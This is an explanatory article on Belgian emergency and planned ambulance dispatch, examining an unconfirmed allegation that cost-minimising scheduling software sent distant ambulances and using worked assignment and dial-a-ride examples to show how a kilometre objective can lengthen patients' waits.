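# Ambulance dispatch optimised for operating cost: the Belgian case and the risk to patients

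## How ambulances are dispatched in Belgium

Ambulance dispatch means deciding which vehicle and crew go to which patient, and when. Belgium has separate systems for emergencies and planned patient transport. Emergency response is a federal responsibility and starts with a call to 112, the emergency number. The regions regulate planned transport, which patients book ahead for non-urgent journeys such as a ride to dialysis or the trip home after an operation. Some organisations drive for both systems, but the rules for choosing a vehicle differ, as do the rules on who pays for its kilometres. Both sets of rules are relevant to the reported case in which software designed to reduce operating costs sent a distant ambulance while a nearer one stood idle.

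### From a 112 call to the hospital

A person who dials 112 in Belgium first chooses between ambulance, fire department and police, and the call then goes to one of ten emergency centres. Brussels and nine of the ten provincial capitals each have a centre. Calls from Walloon Brabant go to the Hainaut centre in Mons. According to *Key data in healthcare* (2024), an overview by the federal health ministry (FPS Public Health), the interior ministry runs the centres outside Brussels, and the Brussels fire and emergency service runs the Brussels centre. The ten centres had 447 operators in 2023 and took 2,559,690 emergency calls that year. They are short of staff, and since 2023 a centre that cannot keep up has passed calls to a neighbouring province that works in the same language.

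The operator questions the caller using the Belgian Medical Regulation Manual, a set of flow charts that lead from symptoms to a severity level. Each level has its own response, and the more serious levels call for one of three kinds of crew. An ordinary ambulance carries at least two paramedics, who give basic life support. A Paramedical Intervention Team, or PIT, has a paramedic and a specialised emergency nurse, who may perform some medical acts under standing orders and can consult a doctor remotely. A Mobile Emergency Group (MUG in Dutch, SMUR in French) brings an emergency doctor and a nurse, and an ambulance always goes with it.

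| Severity level | The patient's situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Immediate threat to life, or immediate treatment needed | MUG/SMUR and ambulance |
| Severe | Threat to life in the short term | PIT |
| Serious | Rapid hospital admission needed for treatment, observation or tests | Ambulance |
| Moderate | No threat to life, but rapid treatment needed | General practitioner within 2 hours |
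| Minor | Care needed, no immediate threat to life | General practitioner within 12 hours |
| Non-urgent | Care can wait for office hours | The patient's own practice |

The operator may send only services that have signed an agreement with the health ministry. In January 2024, 116 services had done so, among them fire and rescue zones, hospitals, Red Cross associations and private companies. In February 2024, these services had 379 ambulance crews and 41 PIT crews on call, and the country had 94 MUG/SMUR functions. When the operator dispatches a vehicle, responsibility passes from the interior ministry to the health ministry. Belgium had 755,284 emergency interventions in 2022, according to Healthy Belgium, the government's health data site. Ambulances went out 687,899 times, PITs 69,814 times and MUG/SMUR teams 132,778 times, and often more than one vehicle went to the same patient.

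How soon help arrives depends partly on where the crew is waiting. At 345 of the 420 ambulance and PIT posts, the crew is on duty at the departure point. At 26 posts, the paramedics wait at home and must first travel to the departure point. The other 49 use both arrangements. The federal government and the ambulance services have agreed that a team should arrive within 15 minutes of the 112 call in 90% of interventions. FPS Public Health found that in 2022 the first team arrived within 15 minutes in 77% of interventions, within 20 minutes in 92% and within 30 minutes in 98%. Wallonia's 15-minute figure was below the national average.

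Those percentages depend heavily on what planners call coverage, the share of an area or population that a free ambulance can reach within a set time. The ministry gives the example of the south of Antwerp province, where converting ambulances into PITs improved care for some of the sicker patients but cut the number of ordinary ambulances for the Mechelen-Bonheiden area from three to one. Patients who needed an ordinary ambulance had to wait longer, and the federal health inspector decided to add a vehicle at Mechelen.

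At the house, the crew examines the man and starts treatment. If the paramedics think he needs a doctor and none has come, they can ask for a MUG/SMUR. They then normally drive him to the nearest hospital with a specialist emergency department, which the 112 centre identifies. "Nearest" means the shortest journey time, according to Healthy Belgium. A MUG/SMUR doctor may choose a hospital further away if the diagnosis calls for it, for example if the patient needs neurosurgery. The crew hands the patient over to the emergency department, which must have an emergency doctor and at least two nurses present around the clock, and then returns to base.

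### From a booking to a planned ride

In Flanders, *NDLZ Toelichting aangepaste handleiding verlenging van vergunning* (2026), the guidance on ambulance licences from the regional care department, Departement Zorg, defines plannable transport as a ride requested at least 24 hours ahead on a working day. The carrier and the customer agree time windows in advance. Carriers must be reachable and provide rides from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays other than public holidays.

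CM is one of the health insurance funds that provide Belgians with compulsory cover and, usually, some extra benefits. Its *Non-urgent patient transport* directs members to Mutas, a booking centre that works for several funds. A woman in Flanders who can travel to a hospital consultation only lying down, for example, applies online or by telephone and states whether she needs a stretcher, a wheelchair space or a seat. CM then looks for the most affordable option, according to its members' leaflet *Ziekenvervoer* (2024).

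Mutas contracts carriers to do the driving. The fullest account of how rides reach them is *Naar een goede coördinatie, transparantie en betaalbaarheid van het patiëntenvervoer* (2020), by the Observatorium voor chronische zieken, an official advisory body on chronic illness. Several booking centres in Flanders used an online tool called Booqit, which offered each ride and its price to a carrier, who could accept or refuse. The booking centre therefore has to find a carrier for the woman's ride, and the carrier then assigns one of its vehicles. On the day, the crew takes her from her home to the hospital, often all the way to the right ward if she cannot get there alone. She needs a second ride to get home.

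Larger carriers have more choice in how they assign rides. Departement Zorg counted 64 licensed services for non-urgent ambulance transport in Flanders on 1 January 2026. The median service had four ambulances and the largest had 130. A firm with one ambulance can choose only the order of its rides, but a firm with a hundred must also decide every morning which ambulance takes which ride, and reconsider those assignments whenever a consultation runs late.

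The carriers compete for Mutas's work, partly on price. Mutas's *niet-dringend patiëntenvervoer per ambulance van en naar erkende zorgverstrekkers* (2022), the call for tenders for ambulance transport in Flanders, included price among its award criteria. The contract was to run for one year from January 2023, with up to seven automatic renewals. For Brussels, Mutas's *niet-dringend patiëntenvervoer van een naar erkende zorgverstrekkers* (2023) lists price as the only award criterion. There were ten bidders, and eight carriers, including the Belgian Red Cross and the company Ambuce Rescue Team, shared a contract worth €1 million.

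Some carriers also work for 112. Belgian Red Cross-Flanders' *Transporting patients* advertises more than 120 ambulances for planned journeys, which customers can book directly by calling 105, and adds that the organisation also takes on urgent transport. A service without a federal agreement may do only planned work. Only the "intermediate ambulance" can move between the two fleets. It is designed mostly for planned transport but can join the emergency service in a disaster or temporarily replace a 112 ambulance. The Observatorium notes that Denmark, Wales and Sweden organise some planned journeys from the emergency control room. In Belgium the two kinds of dispatch are separate, so a carrier's rule for planned journeys does not automatically apply to 112 calls.

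### Who pays for the distance

A patient who calls 112 pays a flat fee, whatever the distance. According to CM's *Urgent patient transport*, the fee was €73.62 in May 2025, up from €70.92 in 2024. The ambulance service may not add other charges, and health insurance does not refund any of the fee. The service can charge it as soon as the ambulance arrives, even if the patient stays at home. Before the flat fee began in January 2019, the average bill was about €130 and patients could claim half of it back, according to The Brussels Times' *Ambulance fees will be 60 euros per person across the board*. After the reform, the average patient paid roughly the same as before, but patients who lived far from an ambulance post no longer risked a large bill.

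The state took over that risk. Its subsidy to ambulance services consists of an on-call bonus for keeping crews ready and an "activation premium" for driving. Since 2024 the premium has depended on how many kilometres the service drove the year before, and the 2024 rate was €2 per kilometre. The total subsidy rose from €91.19 million in 2023 to €146.17 million in 2024. A longer drive uses more fuel and crew time, but it also earns the service money. Outside Brussels, the operator who picks the vehicle works for a ministry that neither pays nor receives the premium. Under these payment rules, nobody in the 112 chain has an obvious reason to put saving kilometres ahead of the patient.

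Planned transport works differently, with prices that rise with distance. Rode Kruis-Vlaanderen, the Red Cross in Flanders, charges €145.36 for the first 10 kilometres, €2.14 for each kilometre from the 11th to the 30th and €1.71 for each one after that, according to its *Ziekenvervoer Tarief 2026*. A ride at night or on a Sunday costs €53.44 more. In Brussels the authorities set the tariff. Vivalis.brussels' *Communication relative à l'indexation des tarifs en matière de transport médico-sanitaire* gives a 2026 base price of €143.52, plus €3.17 for each kilometre from the 11th to the 30th and €2.11 for each one after that. A 40-kilometre ride by day costs €205.26 at the Flemish Red Cross and €228.02 under the Brussels tariff.

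Under the Flemish price list, Rode Kruis-Vlaanderen bills only the distance that the ambulance covers with the patient on board. If a crew drives 25 kilometres empty to reach a patient and then 12 kilometres to the hospital, the bill is €149.64, for the 12 kilometres. Had a crew 3 kilometres away taken the job, the bill would have been the same, but the Red Cross would have driven 22 kilometres less. Empty kilometres cost the carrier money and earn it nothing, so it has a direct financial reason to avoid them. In this example, the cheaper ambulance to send is also the quicker one, but that is not always the case.

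When a patient books through a fund, the fund pays most of the bill. CM members pay €55 in 2026 for a single journey lying down, to or from a hospital consultation, and this is due to rise to €58 in January 2027. For dialysis they pay €13.20. CM covers the rest from its members' contributions. At another fund, LM MUTPLUS.be (2023), the patient pays the fixed share to the carrier, the carrier invoices Mutas, and the fund pays the balance. If a fund paid the standard Red Cross price for the 12-kilometre ride above, its share would be €94.64, though funds can negotiate their own rates.

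Outside these arrangements, patients may have to pay for distance. CM's 2024 leaflet priced rides to a specialist's private practice by the kilometre. Its volunteer drivers charged from their own homes, so passengers also paid for the drive to pick them up. The Observatorium found in 2020 that Flemish patients who booked an ambulance directly could pay for the drive from its base and back. It gave the example of a woman who paid €650.40 to travel from Halle to the university hospital in Brussels and €458.23 to return over the same distance in the same type of vehicle.

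Kilometres are only a rough measure of a carrier's costs. Vehicles, bases, training and crews on standby cost money whether or not anyone is driving, and the Observatorium reports that these fixed costs are the largest item in practice. A carrier becomes profitable by fitting enough rides into the day, so the Observatorium recommended central dispatch. A dispatcher who sees all the requests can match one patient's drop-off with another's pickup nearby, combine rides and keep vehicles close to their bases.

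### What an optimisation program does

A human dispatcher can do this matching for a few vehicles, but the number of possible plans soon becomes too large for a person to compare. A single ambulance with ten rides to make can take them in more than 3.6 million different orders. An optimisation program searches the possible plans for the best one. Its designers have to specify what it may choose, which plans are permitted and what "best" means.

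Choosing a hospital is a small problem of the same kind, and Healthy Belgium gives an example. An ambulance leaving Egenhoven, near Leuven, can go to the university hospital at Gasthuisberg, 5 kilometres and 9 minutes away, or to the Heilig Hart hospital, 4.2 kilometres and 10 minutes away. The objective function, meaning the quantity to minimise, is journey time, so the patient goes to Gasthuisberg. If the objective were distance, the patient would go to Heilig Hart and arrive a minute later.

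A constraint is a condition that every permitted plan must meet, regardless of cost. For example, the hospital must have a specialist emergency department, and until now it has also had to be in Belgium. People from Essen, a Belgian town on the Dutch border, go to Brasschaat, 21 kilometres away, because ambulances may not take them to the hospital in Roosendaal on the Dutch side. Belgian dispatchers will soon look for the nearest hospital regardless of the border, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ambulances België binnenkort ook met patiënten naar Brabantse ziekenhuizen* (2026). This removes a constraint without changing the objective, so dispatchers can consider hospitals that the old rule excluded.

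Scheduling a day of planned transport means deciding which ambulance takes which patient, in what order and at what time. Typical constraints are that a patient who must lie down gets a stretcher, that nobody misses an appointment and that crews finish their shifts on time. The objective might be to minimise total kilometres, total cost, minutes of waiting or some mixture. The program ranks the plans that meet the constraints by this objective alone. If the objective is kilometres and no constraint limits the wait, a plan that leaves a patient in a hospital corridor for two hours ranks above one that collects her at once but drives a kilometre further. The Observatorium did not discuss objective functions, but the risks of central dispatch it listed in 2020 included longer waits than with individual transport, and financial considerations that outweigh what the patient's condition requires.

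## What is known about the Belgian case

The Belgian case is an allegation that an ambulance operator used software to reduce its costs, that the software assigned distant ambulances while nearer ones stood idle, and that patients waited longer. No adequate public report supports it. News and web searches in English, Dutch and French turned up no account of the case, though they could have missed one in a parliamentary question, an ambulance federation's newsletter or an incident database.

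Most of the details that would allow anyone to check it are missing too.

| Point | Status | What the allegation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Unknown | No name |
| Software supplier | Unknown | No name |
| Date | Unknown | No year |
| Type of journey | Unknown | An ambulance, which could mean a 112 call or a planned ride |
| Objective | Alleged | Lower operating costs, but no specification or contract |
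| Assignments | Alleged | A distant ambulance instead of a nearer idle one, but no positions or times |
| Delay | Alleged | A longer wait, but no number of minutes |
| Harm | Alleged | A risk to patients, but no particular injury or death |
| Operator's reply | Unknown | None |
| Later change | Unknown | None |

No document supports any of the ten points. No evidence connects the booking centre Mutas or the 112 centres to the alleged assignments, and their prominence as dispatchers is not a reason to assume they were involved.

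If the case happened, it more likely involved planned patient transport than 112 dispatch. Healthy Belgium's description of 112 dispatch does not include reducing distance driven as an aim, and the payment rules give carriers of planned patients a clearer reason to reduce it. This reasoning is based on incentives and cannot show that any carrier acted on them.

The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the Belgian case itself. In a mathematical model, a program that counts only kilometres will sometimes choose the more distant ambulance. This result does not depend on whether a Belgian company ever ran such a program.

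The absence of news reports is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents from news articles, but only when the coverage includes AI concepts. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, these are probably a subset of all incidents. A Belgian newspaper might well call a carrier's program "planning software" and never mention AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts reports from anyone, but somebody first has to know that software was involved, and a patient waiting in a hospital knows only that the ambulance is late.

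### Software that saves kilometres

Some companies in the sector use software to reduce driving. *Vers une bonne coordination, transparence et accessibilité du transport des patients* (2020), the French version of the opinion on patient transport by the Observatoire des maladies chroniques (Observatorium voor chronische zieken), describes Booqit, the online tool that offers rides to carriers. It reports that some logistics companies go further and track each vehicle's position to assign rides so that carriers drive fewer kilometres empty.

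That is the closest documented match to the alleged objective, but the opinion does not identify the companies or give an example of a patient who waited longer because of the tracking. Reducing the distance ambulances drive without a patient can also shorten waits.

The same opinion mentions a trial, supported by the European Regional Development Fund, of a central platform with "intelligent dispatching" for patients who travel lying down. Anyone who needed such a ride could send a request to the platform. The plan in 2020 was to test it in the province of Limburg, then extend it to all of Flanders and to other kinds of transport, including transport for seated patients. The opinion does not give the platform's objective function, and nothing links the trial to the alleged assignments.

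The Observatoire des maladies chroniques also proposed how a central dispatcher should assign transport. The patient's condition would determine the type of vehicle and crew. The system would then check which suitable carriers or volunteers were available nearby and calculate how to get the patient to the destination on time. The design includes proximity and punctuality but no target for the fleet's total kilometres. However, this was advice to ministers, and a carrier could have bought a quite different system.

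The Observatoire's warning about financial considerations concerned overspending on transport, which is a different problem from the one alleged in Belgium. Its example was a patient who could have gone by taxi but was taken by ambulance, at a higher price. The Observatoire also warned about longer waits, but it did not attribute them to a cost-saving program.

Carriers compete on price in Mutas's tenders, which give some idea of what the insurance funds buy. A carrier that wins on price has to keep its costs down for as long as the contract lasts. A 2018 study of non-urgent transport in Flanders by the consultancy Möbius found that crew waiting time and empty kilometres were a large part of the cost, according to a later reply to the health minister from the Observatoire des maladies chroniques (2021). A carrier can reduce the crew's waiting time by having the patient ready and waiting before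 the ambulance comes.

The tenders help explain why a carrier might want software that cuts driving. They are not evidence that a carrier bought such software, or that the program left out patients' waiting time. A buyer can choose the cheapest bidder and still require punctual rides in the contract.

### What patients have complained about

The minister, Frank Vandenbroucke, had asked which other patients compulsory health insurance should help with transport costs. The Observatoire answered with testimonies from patients' organisations and others, after removing the names of hospitals and transport organisations. One testimony is similar to the alleged case.

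A parent in Antwerp described taking a daughter to hospital in Leuven. The girl has epidermolysis bullosa, a rare disease that makes the skin blister and tear easily. For three or four years the family used a taxi service run through their insurance fund, at €10 a journey. They had to book a day ahead. After the appointment, they rang the fund again and waited for a taxi to come from Antwerp. They very often got home at nine or ten at night, and the parent wrote of hunger, exhaustion and depression. On some days they had to get up at four in the morning to change the girl's dressings before another day at the hospital.

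This testimony describes a taxi sent from far away, a long wait and harm to a family. The parent blamed poor communication and motorway traffic, and the account does not mention software. Saving kilometres would not explain the choice of taxi either, because one based in Leuven would have driven the same distance, taking the family to Antwerp and returning empty. Perhaps the fund had a contract only with a firm in Antwerp, but this is not clear from the testimony.

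Most of the other complaints were about money. One patient paid €60 for an urgent ambulance transfer from Charleroi to Jolimont, 42 kilometres away, and €188 for the non-urgent journey back. A woman with throat cancer and a very low income had to pay €1,236 in a year for transport to radiotherapy, after her health insurance's contribution. Another patient, who had prostate cancer and several other conditions, sometimes cancelled appointments because of the cost of the visit and the journey. The Observatoire also compared wheelchair transport prices at five providers in Flanders and five in Wallonia and Brussels. An 80-kilometre journey cost an average of €143 in Flanders and €243 in the other two regions.

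The people who replied wrote about costs because the minister had asked about reimbursement, so their focus on bills doesn't show that Belgian patients are unconcerned about delays. Their testimonies are good evidence that planned transport sometimes serves patients badly. But few respondents could have known how a dispatcher had picked their vehicle, so the testimonies have almost no bearing on whether an optimisation program was at fault.

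### Other reasons for a distant ambulance

Even a well-documented case of a distant ambulance being sent while a closer one was idle would not show why it happened. The closer vehicle may belong to a different fleet, and a passer-by would have no way to tell. For example, a patient waiting outside a hospital for a planned ride home might see an ambulance parked at the entrance, but that ambulance cannot simply take the booking if it is on call for 112.

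Booking centres have contracts with carriers in different regions, and the nearest free ambulance may belong to a carrier that has no contract with the patient's fund. Even a carrier with a contract can send only a vehicle it has at its disposal. With Booqit, a nearby carrier could also refuse a ride, leaving the booking centre to find another firm further away. Patients told the Observatoire that journeys from one region to another were often difficult, and that fares rose outside a carrier's zone.

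The nearest crew is not always suitable. Flanders requires two trained ambulance attendants for a patient who travels lying down, so a nearby car with only a driver cannot take one. An ambulance worker told the Observatoire that patients in a psychiatric crisis can also need two attendants, in case they try to get away, and that others need oxygen. In 2020 there was no fixed criterion for when a patient should have a nurse or doctor on board, so two dispatchers could disagree about whether the nearest crew was suitable for the same booking.

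A shortage of vehicles or staff causes long drives even when no computer is involved. The Belgian multiple sclerosis league had two volunteer drivers who were finding it increasingly hard to continue, and nobody to replace them. Distances in rural areas make this worse. In 2019, members of one insurance fund in the province of Luxembourg lived on average 35 kilometres in a straight line from the hospital where they had their consultations, against 9.6 kilometres in the province of Liège. An ambulance that takes a Luxembourg patient to hospital is away for longer, so the next patient may have to wait for it or be sent one from further away.

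Legal rules can have the same effect. Belgian ambulances may not take patients to Dutch hospitals other than Maastricht UMC+, according to 4Nieuws' *Belgische ambulance straks naar NL-ziekenhuis* (2026). Omroep Brabant was already reporting on this rule in 2009. A planned change that would let them use Dutch hospitals should be in place by the end of 2026, according to BRF's *Rettungswagen sollen künftig niederländische Krankenhäuser ansteuern dürfen*. The rule governs the choice of hospital, not of ambulance, but a border crew that has to drive past the nearest hospital is also unavailable to its own area for longer.

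Finally, a dispatcher may hold back the nearest ambulance on purpose. If it is the only one covering a town, sending it could leave the next caller with no ambulance nearby. *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* tested this idea in a simulation of a large Dutch emergency region. A rule designed to reduce late arrivals cut their share by 18% compared with the closest-idle rule, which always sends the free ambulance that can arrive first. However, the average response time rose by 37%, so some patients waited longer even though the rule was not meant to save money. The researchers did not recommend it for practical use.

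### Records that would settle the question

To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need a record from the moment when the dispatcher or the software chose the vehicle. It should include the time of the request, the pickup time the carrier had promised, and the position and status of every ambulance. An "idle" status would need careful interpretation, since a parked ambulance may be free for an hour or only for the ten minutes before its next booking. The investigator would also need to know each crew's qualifications, when its shift ended and which contracts it could work under.

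The other half of the evidence is inside the program, where a good log would record, for each ride, which vehicles the program treated as permitted, their scores and the version of the objective function in use. Suppose a patient waits for an ambulance 25 kilometres away while another is parked 3 kilometres from the door. A constraint caused the wait if the program excluded the nearer ambulance because it had no stretcher, whereas the objective caused it if the nearer one was permitted but the program rejected it because sending it would have cost more.

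An investigator with access to the software could check this by rerunning it with the same data and constraints but changing the objective from lowest cost to earliest arrival. If the nearer ambulance then gets the job, the cost objective caused the original choice. If the distant one still gets it, the investigator can remove the constraints one at a time until the result changes. A single ride would not be enough to fault the program, because a sensible plan may make one patient wait a little so that another does not wait for hours. Several months of rides would show whether patients repeatedly waited longer so that the operator could save money.

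The record must also include people's decisions, because a dispatcher may have rejected the program's first choice and sent the distant ambulance, or a nearby carrier may have turned the ride down before the program considered its vehicles.

For a 112 call, public bodies would hold much of this information, mostly the interior ministry and the federal health ministry (SPF Santé publique). For a planned ride, the booking centre would have the request and any refusals, while the carrier would have the vehicle positions and perhaps the program's scores. In 2020, the Observatoire said that central dispatch needed, among other things, better data exchange between carriers, funds, hospitals and authorities.

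A patient who suspects that software caused a delay would have trouble pursuing a complaint. In Flanders, complaints normally go first to the service concerned, which may be the carrier that holds the log. If the two sides can't find a solution, the patient can turn to a commission that includes carriers, insurance funds, care institutions and patients' organisations. The Observatoire found that people with complaints about bills often did not know whom to approach, and that they had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

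## How minimising kilometres selects a distant ambulance

For a single call, the ambulance with the fewest kilometres to drive to the patient is the nearest one, so a program that minimised only that distance would not produce the pattern alleged in Belgium. A program that minimises the driving of the whole fleet, including the empty drives back to base, can choose a more distant ambulance. A carrier pays for all of that driving, so the fleet's total is the more natural figure to minimise.

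### One patient and two ambulances

In this example, positions are in kilometres along a straight road. A patient at 0 needs a ride to the hospital at +10. One ambulance is idle at its base at −5. Another has just dropped off a patient at +40 and has to return to its base, which is beside the hospital. Both crews are suitable, and both vehicles travel at 60 km/h, so a kilometre takes a minute.

If the carrier sends the near ambulance, it drives 5 km to the patient, 10 km to the hospital and 15 km back to base, while the far ambulance drives 30 km home empty. If the carrier sends the far ambulance instead, it drives 40 km to the patient and 10 km to the hospital, where it is based, and the near ambulance stays where it is.

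| | Near ambulance sent | Far ambulance sent |
|---|---|---|
| Near ambulance drives | 30 km | 0 km |
| Far ambulance drives | 30 km | 50 km |
| Fleet total | 60 km | 50 km |
| Patient waits | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |

A program that minimises the fleet total therefore sends the far ambulance. The carrier saves 10 km and the patient waits 35 minutes longer.

What decides the matter is each ambulance's extra kilometres, the distance that the job adds to the whole fleet's driving. For an ambulance now at *v* that would otherwise drive to its base at *b*, with the patient at *p* and the hospital at *h*, the formula is:

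extra kilometres = d(v, p) + d(p, h) + d(h, b) − d(v, b)

Here d is the driving distance between two places. The near ambulance is already at its base, so its extra kilometres are 5 + 10 + 15 − 0 = 30. The far ambulance's extra kilometres are 40 + 10 + 0 − 30 = 20. Although it is eight times as far from the patient, its total is lower because the formula subtracts the 30 km it had to drive anyway.

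Because of that subtraction, moving the far ambulance even further away does not change its extra kilometres. At +100, they are 100 + 10 + 0 − 90, which is still 20. The program would make the same choice, although the patient would now wait an hour and 40 minutes. Moving the near ambulance closer would produce a tie at best. If its base were at the patient's front door, its extra kilometres would be 0 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 20, so the objective would not favour it over a free ambulance 100 km away.

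In this example, the program sends the far ambulance only because that ambulance is already going roughly the patient's way and the program counts the drive home. If the far ambulance's base were at +40, where it dropped off its last patient, the job would add 80 km and the program would send the near ambulance. It would also send the near ambulance if it stopped counting when the patient reached the hospital, because the near one would then score 15 km and the far one 50 km. A supplier could truthfully describe a program that uses either way of counting as minimising kilometres. Two ambulances on a straight road can't show how often a program would send the distant one in practice, because that depends on where a carrier has its bases and where its patients live.

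The cheaper plan leaves an ambulance free at −5, which may help the next patient on that side of town. But the program does not count this benefit, and it would make the same choice if nobody lived there.

Dispatchers almost always send the closest idle ambulance unless the incident calls for a special vehicle, according to *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning* (Jagtenberg, 2016), a thesis based mainly on Dutch cases. In the example, a dispatcher following this rule would compare 5 minutes with 40 and ignore the drive home. *Management and Visualization Tools for Emergency Medical Services*, a 2024 paper on software for ambulance control rooms, separates ambulance selection (which vehicle to send to a call) from ambulance reassignment (what a vehicle should do once it is free). The example combines the two problems because the far ambulance has just become free. Jagtenberg adds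 that emergency ambulance providers also handle non-urgent transport, for which researchers have developed separate models. A carrier that used one of those models for urgent calls would also be applying its objective to them.

### Two patients and two ambulances

Even if the program leaves out the drive home and minimises only the distance from the ambulances to the patients, it can produce a bad assignment when two patients, one critical and one stable, need an ambulance at the same moment.

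| | Critical patient | Stable patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance A | 4 km | 3 km |
| Ambulance B | 12 km | 13 km |

There are two possible plans. Sending A to the critical patient and B to the stable one takes 4 + 13 = 17 km. Sending A to the stable patient and B to the critical one takes 3 + 12 = 15 km. The program picks the second plan, and at 60 km/h the critical patient waits 12 minutes instead of 4.

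The 2 km saving is easier to see on a straight road, with ambulance A at 0 km, the stable patient at 3 km, the critical patient at 4 km and ambulance B at 16 km. In the 17 km plan, A drives past the stable patient to reach the critical one, and B drives past the critical patient to reach the stable one, so both cover the kilometre between the patients. Swapping the ambulances removes that kilometre from both journeys.

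This is a small case of what mathematicians call the assignment problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of sending ambulance *i* to patient *j*, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan sends that ambulance to that patient and 0 if it does not. The task is then:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every patient *j*

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every ambulance *i*

xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1

The first condition gives every patient exactly one ambulance, and the second stops the plan from sending an ambulance to two places at once. The Hungarian method, an algorithm from the 1950s, finds the cheapest pairing quickly and exactly, without listing every possible one. The choice of B for the critical patient is therefore not a software fault, since 15 is less than 17.

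These formulas don't include severity, so the program would send the same ambulances to the same addresses if the two patients swapped conditions. Minimising minutes instead of kilometres would have sent the near ambulance in the first example, but it doesn't help here. The total wait is 15 minutes if B goes to the critical patient and 17 under the other plan, so a program that minimised average response time would also send B. To protect the critical patient, the designers have to put severity into the program, for instance as a heavier weight or a time limit.

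A dispatcher who takes calls one by one may do better or worse than the program, depending on the order of the calls. If the critical call comes first, the closest-idle rule sends A, and the stable patient gets B. If the stable call comes first, A has already left when the critical call arrives, and B has to go to the critical patient unless the dispatcher diverts A.

The assignment formulas also apply to the example with the hospital and the two bases. If c is the distance to the patient, it is 5 for the near ambulance and 40 for the far one, so the solver sends the near one. If c is the extra kilometres, it is 30 for the near ambulance and 20 for the far one, so with the same fleet and patient the solver sends the far one.

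### A full day of planned rides

For planned patient transport, a carrier has to work out each ambulance's whole sequence of journeys, because one ambulance may make ten in a day and each drop-off determines where the next drive begins. Researchers usually model this mathematically as a dial-a-ride problem, which involves planning shared door-to-door journeys with pickup times and limits on riding time.

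With *n* patients there are *n* pickup stops, numbered 1 to *n*, and *n* drop-off stops, numbered *n* + 1 to 2*n*. Patient *i* gets in at stop *i* and out at stop *n* + *i*. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance from stop *i* to stop *j*, and let xᵢⱼₖ be 1 if vehicle *k* drives straight from one to the other. Each vehicle also starts and ends its route at a base, and the sum includes those drives. The usual objective is:

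minimise Σₖ Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ xᵢⱼₖ

Most of the detail is in the constraints. In *A multi-directional local search metaheuristic for a bi-objective dial-a-ride problem*, Molenbruch, Braekers and Caris (2015) used a standard set of them that Jean-François Cordeau and Gilbert Laporte defined in 2003. In the table, Bᵢ is the time when boarding or alighting begins at stop *i*, and sᵢ is how long it takes.

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
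|---|---|---|
| One vehicle per patient | Stops *i* and *n* + *i* are on the same route, in that order | The crew that collects a patient also delivers her |
| Time window | eᵢ ≤ Bᵢ ≤ lᵢ | The stop begins no earlier than eᵢ and no later than lᵢ |
| Ride-time limit | Bₙ₊ᵢ − (Bᵢ + sᵢ) ≤ L | No patient spends longer than L on board |
| Capacity | Patients on board ≤ Q | Nobody travels without a place |
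| Route duration | End of route − start of route ≤ T | The crew finishes on time |

The patient states a preferred time for either departure or arrival, and the planner sets a time window around it by allowing a maximum deviation. The ride-time limit then determines the window for the other end of the journey.

The model treats all pickup times within the window as equally good. Suppose a patient is ready to leave hospital at 2 p.m. and the window runs until 3 p.m. Pickups at 2.05 and 2.40 both meet the constraint, and the objective contains no term for the 35 minutes between them, so she gets whichever pickup keeps the fleet's total kilometres lower. The ride-time limit does not restrict her wait, because it starts only once she is on board. In the example with the near and far ambulances, her ride takes 10 minutes whichever one comes.

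Patient transport models usually minimise the vehicles' total distance, according to *MILP models of a patient transportation problem* (2024). Other objectives are possible. For services that carry disabled passengers and others who cannot use ordinary transport, *Optimizing Demand-Responsive Paratransit Operations* (2020) rejects distance as the primary objective. It studies a small fleet serving a large rural area in the United States, and weighs the vehicles' operating time against the passengers' waiting time, meaning the gap between scheduled and actual pickups and drop-offs. *Event-based MILP models for ridepooling applications* (2021) lists other common objectives, including accepting as many requests as possible and minimising the longest wait. A carrier that wanted software to reduce waiting could therefore use existing mathematical methods.

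In the same paper, the commercial case for shared rides is that passengers accept longer journeys in exchange for lower fares. This does not apply well to Belgian patient transport, because a CM member pays the same fixed share for a ride to a hospital consultation however late the ambulance is and however few kilometres it drove. Any saving goes first to the carrier, and perhaps later to the fund if the carrier bids lower for the next contract.

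### How a solver searches for a plan

Dial-a-ride problems are much harder than assignment problems. *An Enhanced Approach for the Dial a ride problem with drivers preferences* (2024) describes them as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. One vehicle with ten patients can visit its 20 stops in about 2.4 quadrillion orders, even if each pickup must come before its drop-off. Capacity and time windows rule out most of these orders, but the solver still has to search the rest for a good one.

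For small problems, the program can find the best plan and prove that it is the best. It first allows fractional decisions, such as sending half an ambulance to each of two patients. This makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the kilometres any real plan would require. The program then picks one fractional decision and splits the problem into two branches, one in which the ambulance makes the trip and one in which it doesn't. It calculates a new bound for each branch. Once it has a complete plan of, say, 400 km, it can discard any branch whose bound is above 400 km without examining the plans inside. The search ends when no remaining branch could contain a better plan. Commercial solvers such as CPLEX, which the 2024 paper used, work broadly in this way, with many refinements.

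For larger problems, planners use heuristics, which look for a good plan without proving it is the best. Molenbruch and colleagues' 2015 heuristic begins by inserting patients into routes one at a time. If the objective is to minimise distance, the natural way to score an insertion is by the extra driving it causes. Inserting a patient's pickup *p* and drop-off *h* between stops *a* and *b* adds d(a, p) + d(p, h) + d(h, b) − d(a, b). This is the earlier formula for extra kilometres, so the step that assigned the far ambulance in the straight-road example is an ordinary part of building a schedule.

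The program then tries to improve the first plan with several kinds of move:

- It takes one patient out of a route and puts her in the best permitted position in any route. When distance is the objective, it starts with the patient who causes the longest detour.
- It exchanges two patients between positions.
- It looks for long drives without passengers and exchanges the groups of rides on either side of them with groups from other routes.
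- It removes a share of the patients, choosing ones whose journeys are close in time and place, and inserts them again. This helps it leave a plan that no small move can improve.

After a removal, the algorithm inserts patients a little more carefully than it did the first time, by comparing each unplaced patient's best position with the second best. A patient with a large gap between the two is good to insert early. But the gap is measured by the objective, so under a distance objective it is the carrier's extra kilometres, not the patient's extra minutes.

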